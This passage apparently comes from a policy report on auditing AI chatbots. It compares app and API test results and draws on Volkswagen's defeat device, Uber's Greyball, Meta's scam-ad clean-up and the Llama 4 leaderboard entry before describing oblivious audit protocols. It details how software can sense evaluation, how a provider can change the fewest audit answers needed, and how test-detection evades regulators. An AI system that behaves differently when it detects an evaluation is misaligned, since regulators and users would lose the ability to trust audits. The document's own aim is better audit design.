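Little research directly measures regional differences. Steel and colleagues ran their attacks only from Canada, but they also compared the companies' published rules, which differ by region. Canadian users of Meta AI get the same memory and personalisation features as Americans, while Europeans get a restricted version. OpenAI requires some users in Italy to verify their age within 60 days or lose features.

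Elections are another reason for providers to change a product for a particular time or place. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) describe a separate layer in Microsoft's Copilot that blocked answers to election questions, apparently added in May 2024. When they tested Gemini's web version in July 2024, it was also refusing to answer election questions.

### Whether the app or the API is safer

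Neither the app nor the API is consistently safer, even within one product. In the Canadian audit, ChatGPT's app resisted more harmful requests than the API did, but in Klem and Peters's tests it was more sycophantic. Klem and Peters also cite Lipphardt and colleagues (2026), who found that the apps for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated sensitive prompts more strictly than the APIs did.

Those results suggest that apps tend to be stricter than APIs about forbidden subjects and softer with the user, but there are enough exceptions to make this a poor guide. Gemini's app gave in to slightly more attacks than its API, and DeepSeek's app flattered users less than its API did. The tendency would make commercial sense, since a company wants its app to be pleasant and to avoid bad press.

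On one question, Scarso and colleagues found gaps between API and web scores in both directions. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro rated the ethnonationalist claim at 15 through the API and 36 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast rated it at 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web, while GPT-5.2 gave about 20 on both. Grok's web average came from 13 replies of just zero and two scores of about 40, and in one reply the model answered 40 and then added a zero. The researchers interpreted this as a malfunction rather than a change of judgement. They also set the API's temperature to zero, which they could not do on the web, so some of the difference in how much the scores varied comes from the test itself.

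Two studies of the same model on the same benchmark can disagree. On the two-sided disputes, Klem and Peters found that GPT-5.3 cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Wang and colleagues found that it did so three points less often in the app, a difference that could be chance. They used 100 disputes rather than 1,000, and ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. The sample size alone is unlikely to explain a disagreement that large. The plan, the date or the model snapshot behind the name might explain it, but outsiders cannot check which.

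This unpredictability matters most near a threshold. Suppose a regulator required chatbots to resist at least half of the Canadian attacks. ChatGPT would have passed in the app but failed through the API, while Claude would have passed in both and Gemini would have failed in both. An auditor could not have known beforehand which of the three needed a second test. An app result would also not help a business that builds its own product on the API, without the app's filters.

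Most exam scores moved by a few points, and the larger changes tended to involve flattery, delusions and refusals. This gives some support to choosing tests by risk, since an auditor short of time could start with those areas. But the second-largest gap that Wang and colleagues found was on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns that an auditor choosing by risk would probably have left out. GPT-5.4's score on it dropped by 19 points.

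## What emissions defeat devices show about hidden settings

Volkswagen set out to mislead regulators with engine software that cleaned a diesel car's exhaust properly during official tests and far less at other times. It sold such cars in the US for about six years. Researchers have since analysed the software in detail, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. No study of the gaps between chatbots' apps and APIs has shown that a provider intended to mislead auditors. US law already required carmakers to declare settings of this kind, so the Volkswagen case is also evidence of how much a duty to declare can achieve.

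### A test that cars could recognise

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but creates more soot, which clogs the car's filter. Another system, the NOx trap, stores the gas in a catalyst, but the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to empty it. A carmaker can therefore offer better fuel economy and longer-lasting parts by running these systems at less than full strength when nobody is measuring emissions.

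For most of the history of emissions rules, officials measured emissions only in a laboratory. The car's wheels turn on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that keeps the car in place, while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main US pattern, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that regulators publish the pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly. Carmakers therefore also know exactly what a car under test will experience, as an AI developer would if an auditor asked the same questions in the same order every year.

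Software can behave differently outside tests if it detects a single sign that no test is happening. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This stopped the engine from stalling but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit, and the official test took place with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars. An AI provider could use an older account as the same kind of sign, because auditors often test with new accounts.

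Regulators had seen such designs before. In 1973 Volkswagen agreed to pay $120,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a complaint that it had not disclosed two temperature switches that affected emissions. Declaration worked as intended for the 1974 model year, when Volkswagen listed the switches in its application, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected them, and Volkswagen took them out.

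A much larger case followed in 1998, when seven makers of diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled claims that their software kept emissions controls on during the 20-minute laboratory test and turned them off in steady highway driving. With the controls off, the trucks emitted up to three times the permitted NOx. The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend more than $1 billion to fix the problem. EPA continued to certify diesel cars in the laboratory.

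### What US law bans and what carmakers must declare

US rules define an *auxiliary emission control device* (AECD) as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear "or any other parameter" to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emissions controls, according to the text reproduced in Law Insider's *Auxiliary Emission Control Device (AECD) definition*. Most cars have AECDs, and they are legal. Some give the engine more power to climb a steep hill or pull a heavy load, as Scientific American explained.

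A *defeat device* is an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) that makes the emissions controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. The definition excludes a device if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the device is needed to protect the vehicle from damage or accident, if it does no more than help the engine start, or if it applies only to emergency vehicles. The effect on the road is enough to meet the definition unless an exception applies, so a regulator does not have to prove that the software recognised a test or that anyone meant to cheat.

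To get permission to sell a car, the maker must list its auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs), say what each one senses and explain why it is not a defeat device. Similar duties apply to other engines. Under one federal rule for small engines, manufacturers must count devices separately if they "modulate or activate differently from each other", and must give enough detail for EPA to check each device against the ban on defeat devices. By the same standard, if one flag relaxed a chatbot's filter for long conversations and another relaxed it for paying users, a register of the chatbot's settings would need two entries.

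Once EPA identifies a design as a possible defeat device, the manufacturer has to satisfy the agency that the design does not reduce emissions control unnecessarily, according to the rule as reproduced by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network. If an AI regulator had the same power, the provider would have to explain what a suspicious flag was for, so the regulator would not have to work it out.

Volkswagen left its defeat device out of its certification application, and EPA certified the cars. The duty to declare the device did not prevent or reveal the fraud, but it simplified the legal case once the device was discovered, because EPA could argue that the cars on the road were not the ones described in the application it had approved.

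### How three cars exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesel cars sold under strict US emissions limits performed on the road, and expected them to do well. The project award was about $69,000, according to a presentation by the West Virginia University engineers who did the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

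*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars on five routes in California, covering highways, cities and hills. The team first checked each car's computer for fault codes and found none, then measured emissions on the road with portable instruments. The cars, labelled A, B and C in the report, were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. California's regulator also ran the two Volkswagens through the standard laboratory test, where the limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

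| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, a pass |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, a pass |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | At or below it, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

The team drove the cars with warm engines, so the extra NOx that cold engines usually emit could not explain the results. The Passat also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State and averaged about six times the limit. It met the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, so somebody who had tested it only there would have concluded that the car was clean.

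The BMW's result shows that a gap between test and road emissions does not by itself prove cheating. On hills, the car emitted ten times the limit, more than the Passat's average on the long trip. Hard climbing strains any emissions system, and the road figures alone could not distinguish a car with a defeat device from one operating near its design limits. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three vehicles and did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating.

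Their report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and in December it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board tested updated cars from May 2015, in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had achieved little. In one test, its engineers repeated one part of the standard laboratory cycle over and over. The urea system was hot enough to work, but NOx kept rising.

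That small change probably revealed more than another run of the standard test would have. D'Argenio and Köhl survey mathematical methods for finding defeat devices, either by analysing the code or by testing the car from outside. One idea is that a small change in the test should cause only a small change in emissions, so a jump just outside the official cycle needs explaining. Someone auditing a chatbot could apply the same idea by rewording well-known test questions and checking whether its refusal rate suddenly drops.

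When Volkswagen's technical explanations did not fit the new results, EPA and California told the company that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it accounted for the emissions. Volkswagen admitted in early September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds*. On 18 September, EPA issued a notice of violation covering 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. By mid-2020 the affair had cost it more than $33 billion.

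A small research grant was enough to discover that the cars' emissions differed between the laboratory and the road. Establishing why took another sixteen months and a threat to stop sales, even though the company had full details of the cause in its files throughout.

### The switch in the engine software

In a 2017 paper, Contag and colleagues analysed a type of engine computer that Bosch makes for many diesel cars. They got official software from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, and other copies and technical documents from car enthusiasts who modify engines for speed. They checked that important parts of the documents matched the code, because they could not be sure the leaked copies were genuine.

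The Volkswagen switch was called the "acoustic condition". Bosch's documents describe it as specific to the customer, meaning the carmaker. It put the car in its clean mode when the engine started, if temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits. The software then checked for signs that the car was not being tested.

It did this by measuring the time *t* since the car had first passed a set speed, and the distance *d* it had driven. For each official cycle, which can be numbered *i*, the software held a lower curve *L*ᵢ and an upper curve *U*ᵢ. The car still matched that cycle only if

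*L*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*t*)

at every moment so far. Suppose, for illustration, that the curves for one cycle allowed between 5 and 8 kilometres after ten minutes. A driver stuck in traffic who had covered only 2 kilometres would fall outside them, and the software would strike that cycle off for the rest of the trip. When it had struck off every cycle on its list, it switched the engine to its dirtier mode.

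Most of the defeat device's mistakes therefore favoured Volkswagen. If an ordinary trip happened to resemble a test, the car stayed in its clean mode for longer and used a little more fuel, but a car being tested on rollers was unlikely to switch to the dirty mode. Cars also began every trip in the clean mode, so a short test could miss the switch, much as a short conversation made GPT-4o in ChatGPT look safer than it was after fifteen turns.

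The researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for pairs of curves like these. It scanned more than 900 versions of Volkswagen's engine software, typically in less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of them, at least one curve was active. In the others, the carmaker had turned the mechanism off by setting its curves so that no trip could match. Counting every copy of the code would therefore have overstated the cheating, just as counting every flag in leaked chatbot software would overstate how many are in use. In at least 247 versions, the researchers also confirmed that the switch changed how the engine recirculated exhaust gas.

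The mechanism grew more elaborate over time. Documents from 2005 and 2006 show no test cycles on its list, while those from 2009 show seven. Four versions, apparently released on 3 December 2014, also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, which isn't necessary when a car is tested on rollers. Curves in software from that month fitted as many as 17 test cycles, including one that Europe did not introduce until 2017. Curves that fit so many tests also fit a larger number of ordinary trips, so the steering check would have helped to distinguish tests from normal driving.

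By then California was already investigating. In its US plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that staff had added the steering check to cars already on the road through software updates, while telling regulators and customers that the updates were improvements. A regulator that accepts an update as the fix for a hidden setting therefore has to test the updated version too, preferably without telling the company how.

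Bosch wrote the defeat device code, and the researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of it. Volkswagen supplied the numbers that activated it, including the curves. With an AI product, one company can similarly supply the flag system while another decides which users get which settings, so an inspector may need records from both.

Contag and colleagues also found a simpler design in the Fiat 500X. Its software had two separate schedules for cleaning the NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The first could start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, which was long enough to cover Europe's official test of about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. A timer does not strictly detect a test, but it has a similar effect.

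CurveDiff would not have found the Fiat timer, because it searches for curves. The researchers found the timer by hand, after a German environmental group had reported high emissions from the car. Inside inspection was very good at explaining a known problem and at finding copies of a known trick, but much weaker at finding a new one. Labels like "homologation" also helped the researchers. Reviewers could easily overlook a harmless-sounding name such as "acoustic condition" in a declaration with hundreds of entries.

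### What regulators changed

EPA wrote to carmakers on 25 September 2015, a week after the notice to Volkswagen. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency said it would add tests designed to find defeat devices and would no longer rely only on the laboratory. EPA did not tell manufacturers what the new tests would be. It could now vary the speeds, temperatures and routes, which makes it much harder for software to be sure it is not being tested.

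Before the Volkswagen scandal, the US checked cars more thoroughly than Europe. US regulators ran their own confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to ICCT (2015), while only some EU countries tested cars already on the road, and failures there had no legal consequences. The extra checks did not help much with Volkswagen, because repeating a test that the car detects gives the same false pass each time.

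In Europe the problem went well beyond one company. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and the average was more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Many of the carmakers said that exceptions in the law allowed their software to reduce emissions control on the road.

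The EU has required road tests for the approval of new models since September 2017. The car carries portable instruments while it is driven in town, in the country and on motorways. At first it could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. From 2020 the allowance for new models fell to 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams. The tests still cover only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a carmaker could in principle relax the emissions controls just outside that range.

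Carmakers in the EU must also now give the approval authority an extended documentation package, which the authority keeps confidential. The package describes the normal emissions strategy and every auxiliary one, including what triggers each auxiliary strategy and why it is needed. Volkswagen evaded a similar, older duty in the US, but the EU authority now has road results to compare with the package. If a car's emissions jump at 10°C and there is no change at that temperature in the package, the carmaker needs to explain the jump.

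A third change was *market surveillance*, which means testing products already on sale. Since September 2020, EU countries have had to carry out a minimum number of checks each year. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Outsiders have also become better at testing. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious strategies by testing a vehicle, without needing the source code, and applies it to two Mercedes C-Class cars.

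Road emissions from new diesels fell. ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, reported in 2019 that diesels approved under the first road-test rules emitted about three-quarters less NOx in its own tests than earlier diesels approved under the Euro 6 standard. Both groups faced the same laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, and the main regulatory difference was that the newer cars also had to pass on the road. Carmakers fitted better equipment to pass, but publicity and fines may also have pushed them to do so. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the road test, or show how much of the earlier excess came from deliberate cheating. City air improved more slowly than new cars did because older cars stayed in use for years.

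### When a difference counts as cheating

The EU defines a defeat device much as the US does, with a similar exception for protecting the engine from damage. Many carmakers used this exception to justify *thermal windows*, settings that reduce exhaust recirculation when the air is colder or warmer than a chosen range. They argued that recirculation at low temperatures leaves deposits in the engine.

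The EU's Court of Justice read the exception narrowly. In December 2020 it ruled that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up does not count as protecting it from damage. In July 2022 it considered a thermal window in Volkswagen cars that allowed full recirculation only between 15 and 33°C, although much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year. The court held that such a device is lawful only if it is strictly needed to prevent sudden damage that would make driving dangerous, and even then not if it would have to operate for most of the year. Volkswagen had introduced this window in the update that replaced its original switch, and the German authority had approved it. In August 2025 the court added that such approval does not by itself free a carmaker from liability to its customers.

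England's High Court took a different approach in July 2026, in claims by around 1.6 million people against several car manufacturers. The court's summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), describes a defeat device as one that senses something about the test, including its boundary, and operates in order to make the emissions controls work better during the test. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough to prove a defeat device. Both sides agreed that the law had not required the cars, made between 2012 and 2017, to meet the laboratory limits on the road.

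Under that definition, most claims failed. The claimants' lawyers at Leigh Day (2026) report that three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën, had prohibited devices. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports the judge's finding that even the Mercedes device did not make the emissions controls less effective. The court also concluded that if its definition was wrong, most allegations would still have failed, but more would have succeeded, including at least one against each of the five lead manufacturers.

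The claimants' lawyers said they would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal the Dieselgate trial judgment (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The High Court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 on the consequences of any breaches. The carmakers asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*). In the original Volkswagen affair, a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025 and sent two to prison.

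AI regulators will face the same choice of definition. Suppose a chatbot blocks 95% of dangerous requests in the version a provider submits for evaluation, but 70% in the version most users get. Under a rule based on effect, the provider would have to justify this difference. The High Court's approach would also require evidence that the software was sensing an evaluation, and the provider could answer that it was running an experiment. For hosted products, the rule based on effect seems better, provided it has clear exceptions, because an outsider can measure the difference but can rarely prove its purpose. A stricter filter for teenagers, for instance, would need an exception, and the provider should have to show that the filter qualifies.

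Measuring the effect of one setting is difficult even in a car. The High Court said that claimants would usually need test data as well as a desktop analysis. It found none of the proposed ways of isolating one setting's effect on NOx "entirely satisfactory". The Canadian audit of ChatGPT's app and API met the same difficulty. A regulator could order a chatbot's provider to test two versions that differ in only one setting, and could observe the test itself.

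Before the trial in the English case, carmakers had kept the values that control their emissions systems out of the public court documents. In 2025 another judge found "no proper justification" for this, according to Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings*. By then the cars were at least eight years old. An AI provider could fairly say that its current filter settings are more sensitive, but it would be harder to justify keeping settings from several years ago secret.

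### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Volkswagen could not identify the West Virginia engineers who tested its cars. Its software used fixed rules about speed, distance and steering to infer whether a car was being tested. An AI provider knows a user's account, network and payment card, and can change the product for that one account within seconds and change it back afterwards. If a car could do this, a test drive of a few hours would not catch it.

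Cars of the same model run much the same software, apart from updates, so regulators learned something about hundreds of thousands of other cars from the tests on the Jetta and the Passat. But a chatbot account may be in an experiment that reaches only 1% of users, so a result from one account may not apply to the rest.

Evidence also lasts longer in cars than in AI products. Contag and colleagues could study Volkswagen's 2009 engine software years after its release because repair shops and enthusiasts still had copies. Outside OpenAI, the only records of the version that ChatGPT users received on a particular evening are the users' own transcripts. If the company deletes its records, investigators may never be able to reconstruct that version. AI rules would therefore need to set a minimum time for keeping old configurations and logs of which users received them.

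AI auditors have some advantages over emissions testers. A road test needs a car, instruments and a driver, but an AI auditor can write a thousand new variations of a question in an afternoon and use each only once. AI auditors also don't have to publish a fixed test cycle. But it is harder for them to decide what counts as a failure, because NOx is a single quantity with a legal limit, and few of the harms that chatbots cause can be measured against a limit like that.

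A company's declaration of its hidden settings needs to be checked by an independent test that the company cannot tell from ordinary use. Volkswagen had to declare its defeat device and also faced regular laboratory tests, but it evaded both safeguards because its cars could detect when they were being tested. Engineers exposed the device by measuring emissions on the road, where the engine software ran as it did for any other driver. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to test it at unannounced times, through accounts with a normal history, using questions that resemble those of real users. The register of declared settings is still useful alongside such tests because it gives the auditor a stated behaviour to compare with the results and makes it an offence to leave a setting out.

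A regulator also needs a way to make the company explain a discrepancy. Volkswagen did not admit to the switch for more than a year despite the road results, but did so once it faced losing permission to sell its 2016 diesels. A US chatbot provider needs no such permission, so a regulator there can't threaten to withhold it. In the EU, the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. That would be a drastic response to one unexplained flag, and a power to suspend only the configuration that uses it would be easier to use.

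## Online services that treated testers differently, and audits designed to resist it

Online services usually know who is using them, unlike Volkswagen's engine software. The ride-hailing company Uber used that knowledge to keep city officials from seeing its real service. Meta later cleaned up the results of searches that Japanese regulators were likely to make, and entered a special version of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard. Only Uber picked out individual testers, so the three cases call for different defences.

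### Uber's false version of its app

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. On the evening of 5 December, an official from the city's transportation bureau booked four Uber rides outside a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The city used the cancellations in a lawsuit against Uber, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). The explanation did not emerge until March 2017, when The New York Times revealed an Uber tool called Greyball.

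Uber's Greyball tool picked out requests made near the offices of enforcement agencies, and accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers. It could ignore or cancel those requests, or show that no cars were available (Fortune, 2017). In Portland, Uber tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to officials, and denied 29 ride requests in two weeks. Only three of the tagged riders had tried to book.

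Sullivan (2017), then Uber's security chief, wrote in *An update on "greyballing"* that the technology hid the standard app from chosen riders and showed them a different version. Uber used it to run promotions, prevent fraud, protect drivers from violence and let employees test new features. Sullivan announced a ban on using it against local regulators, but said the ban would take time to enforce fully because of how Uber's systems were set up.

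Greyball worked much like the overrides for named users in today's feature-flag software. Such tools have ordinary uses, so evidence of misuse would be in the list of accounts and the reason each was added.

Portland's officials looked for signs that Uber was still evading them by comparing two kinds of check they had made on drivers since April 2015, when Uber got a permit. In the city they ordered rides through the app, which could have recognised them and sent the best drivers. At the airport they walked up to drivers who were waiting for passengers, so the app could not choose the driver. Drivers in the two groups failed at similar rates and for similar reasons, and were similar in age and experience. The officials found no evidence of evasion after April 2015 but added that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

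Chatbot auditors could copy this design, because it compares results the company can manipulate with results it can't. They could collect answers that volunteers received in ordinary use and compare them with the answers that accounts known to the provider get to the same questions.

Uber's first reply to the city was incomplete. In April 2017 it admitted what it had done in 2014 but declined to hand over the Greyball software or the instructions for using it, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017). Its Portland manager complained that the investigation had become politically charged, and Uber stressed that the city had found no wrongdoing since 2014. Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) reports that Uber later complied with a subpoena and that the city closed the case without a penalty.

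The bureau surveyed 60 US agencies, and 17 replied. Seven of those had suspected a ride-hailing company of using such software, and four said they had evidence. Agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Vuong, a senior auditor for the city of Portland, had recommended that inspections come as a surprise to companies as well as drivers.

### Meta and the searches that regulators made

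In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with fake celebrity endorsements made by AI. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing internal Meta documents, that the company feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue in lost advertising.

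Meta staff realised that Japanese regulators were using the Ad Library, the company's public database of advertisements, as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads there, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

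Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads was not misleading. He said Meta had deleted them from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

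Stone has a point, because ordinary users also stopped seeing the deleted ads. But a clean library shows that the platform is clean only if the searches fairly sample all the ads. Suppose 1,000 scam ads were running in Japan and the popular searches found 200 of them. Deleting those 200 would cut scam ads by 20%, but a regulator repeating the searches would see a 100% drop. The drop in users' reports is better evidence because it does not depend on the library, although it is Meta's own figure and does not show how much the searches contributed.

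Regulators could have tested Stone's argument by trying search terms nobody had used before. If scams had fallen as much in those results as in the results for the old terms, Meta's clean-up would have been as broad as it claimed.

### A special model on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes are used to score each model with the Elo system from chess. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417. That score put it in second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. LMArena then tested the downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, 2025).

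LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so outsiders could see what voters had liked. Meta's special version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its rules.

Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But readers had no warning that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According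 to The Decoder, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

A company can also raise its score by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena's main leaderboard in March, just before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested 10. LMArena did not require companies to release the models they tested. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would still be expected to exceed their true level by about two standard errors by chance. With a standard error of 10 points, that is a gain of about 20 points.

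### Concealment and preparing for a known test

Uber used Greyball to conceal its normal service from officials by giving them a different one. An official whose account Uber did not recognise would have got a car. Anonymity would not have helped the Japanese regulators, because Meta deleted the ads for everybody. Meta could predict the regulators' searches and prepared for them, so the regulators needed to search less predictably.

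Neither defence would have worked on LMArena's leaderboard, where anonymous visitors asked whatever they liked and still judged a different model from the one Meta released. LMArena needed to check that the two models were the same, for example by comparing their hashes. People noticed the mismatch within days because anyone could download and test the released model, which outsiders cannot do with ChatGPT or Claude.

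There appears to be no public case of an AI provider serving a regulator a special version of its chatbot. Meta's leaderboard entry is the closest, but it was served to a website's voters, under a label that partly disclosed that it was a special version. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because Uber's program began as early as 2014 and became public only in 2017, through the press, and few regulators have yet tested chatbots in a way that would reveal special treatment.

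### How few answers a provider has to change

Regulators tell providers about many audits because they need the providers' cooperation. Godinot and colleagues worked out in 2026 how easily a provider can cheat once it knows which questions belong to the audit.

They consider software that answers yes or no, such as a bank's system for approving loans. The regulator compares the approval rates of two groups, say men and women, and tolerates a small gap. The provider can change any answer it sends to the regulator without altering the software that customers use. One changed answer moves the approval rate of a group of *s* people by 1/*s*, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect. If the gap exceeds the tolerance by *d*, the provider needs to change at least

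*d* × *s*

answers, rounded up, where *s* is the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people, half of them women, hiding an excess of 0.01 (one percentage point) takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. If only 40 of the 400 were women, one change would be enough, because it would move their approval rate by 2.5 points.

The example is a little unfair to auditors. With 200 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of about ten points, so this audit couldn't reliably measure a one-point gap. The two changes matter mainly to a provider just over the limit, since hiding an excess of ten points would take 20 changes.

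The auditor's defence is to include *control questions*, for which it already knows how the real system answers. It might have asked them earlier through the provider's public service. If the provider changes its answer to even one of them, the auditor knows that something is wrong. With *k* control questions, *m* changed answers and *n* questions in all, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*,

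where *q* is the probability that the provider cannot tell a control question from the others. With 50 controls that it never recognises, two changes in 400 are caught only about 22% of the time. Twenty changes are caught about 92% of the time, so controls work much better against large deceptions than small ones.

Adding more controls soon defeats the purpose. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two changes, an auditor needs known answers to 311 of the 400 questions. An auditor who could get that many genuine answers through ordinary accounts would have little need for the provider's cooperation.

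### Hiding the audit in a larger pool

Godinot and colleagues propose an *oblivious audit*, in which the provider answers many more questions than the auditor will look at and never learns which ones the auditor looks at.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of questions, for example 2,000.
2. The provider answers all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the table, so it cannot change the answers later.
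3. The auditor picks 400 questions at random and fetches their answers by *private information retrieval*, a method of looking something up in a database without revealing what.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400 answers, and checks any control questions among them.

The retrieval step lets the auditor get one answer from the table without the provider learning which one. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 with a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, then sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching number in the list and adds up the results, which gives an encrypted 1, the third answer. Because the provider does the same work on every answer and only the auditor can decrypt the result, the provider can't tell which answer it returned.

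The retrieval takes little time or data. Looking something up in a 128-kilobyte table, enough for about a million yes/no answers, took 1.1 milliseconds and 8 kilobytes of data. With an 8-gigabyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures exclude the preparation and the work of answering the whole pool.

To measure the benefit, Godinot and colleagues calculated what would happen if a provider tried to hide half its gap on three public datasets. The pool was twice the size of the audit, and the provider failed to recognise 80% of the control questions.

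| What the system predicts, and the groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection with 50 controls, ordinary audit | Chance of detection with 50 controls, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
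| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The provider had to change about four times as many answers in a pool twice as large, so the share it changed doubled. This was because a random sample can show a larger gap than the whole pool, so a provider needs a safety margin to be confident of passing. In these calculations, the margin was so large that the provider's best option was to remove the entire gap instead of half of it.

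A bolder provider could remove only half the gap across the pool and hope for a favourable sample. It would change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the control questions would be no more likely to catch it. But under this protocol it would fail about half the time, whereas in an ordinary audit the same lie would pass unless a control question exposed it.

The provider also sees the whole pool, so it could behave well on those 2,000 questions and badly on everything else. The pool therefore has to resemble what real users ask. Godinot and colleagues considered letting the auditor send encrypted questions that the model could answer without the provider being able to read them, but this still takes too much computation for most uses.

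### Correct answers that the provider has not seen

An auditor sometimes knows the correct answer to a question without knowing how the real system answers it. For instance, a regulator checking a social network's filter could collect posts that the filter clearly ought to allow. If the provider's answers in the audit contained too many errors, the provider might be changing them to look fair.

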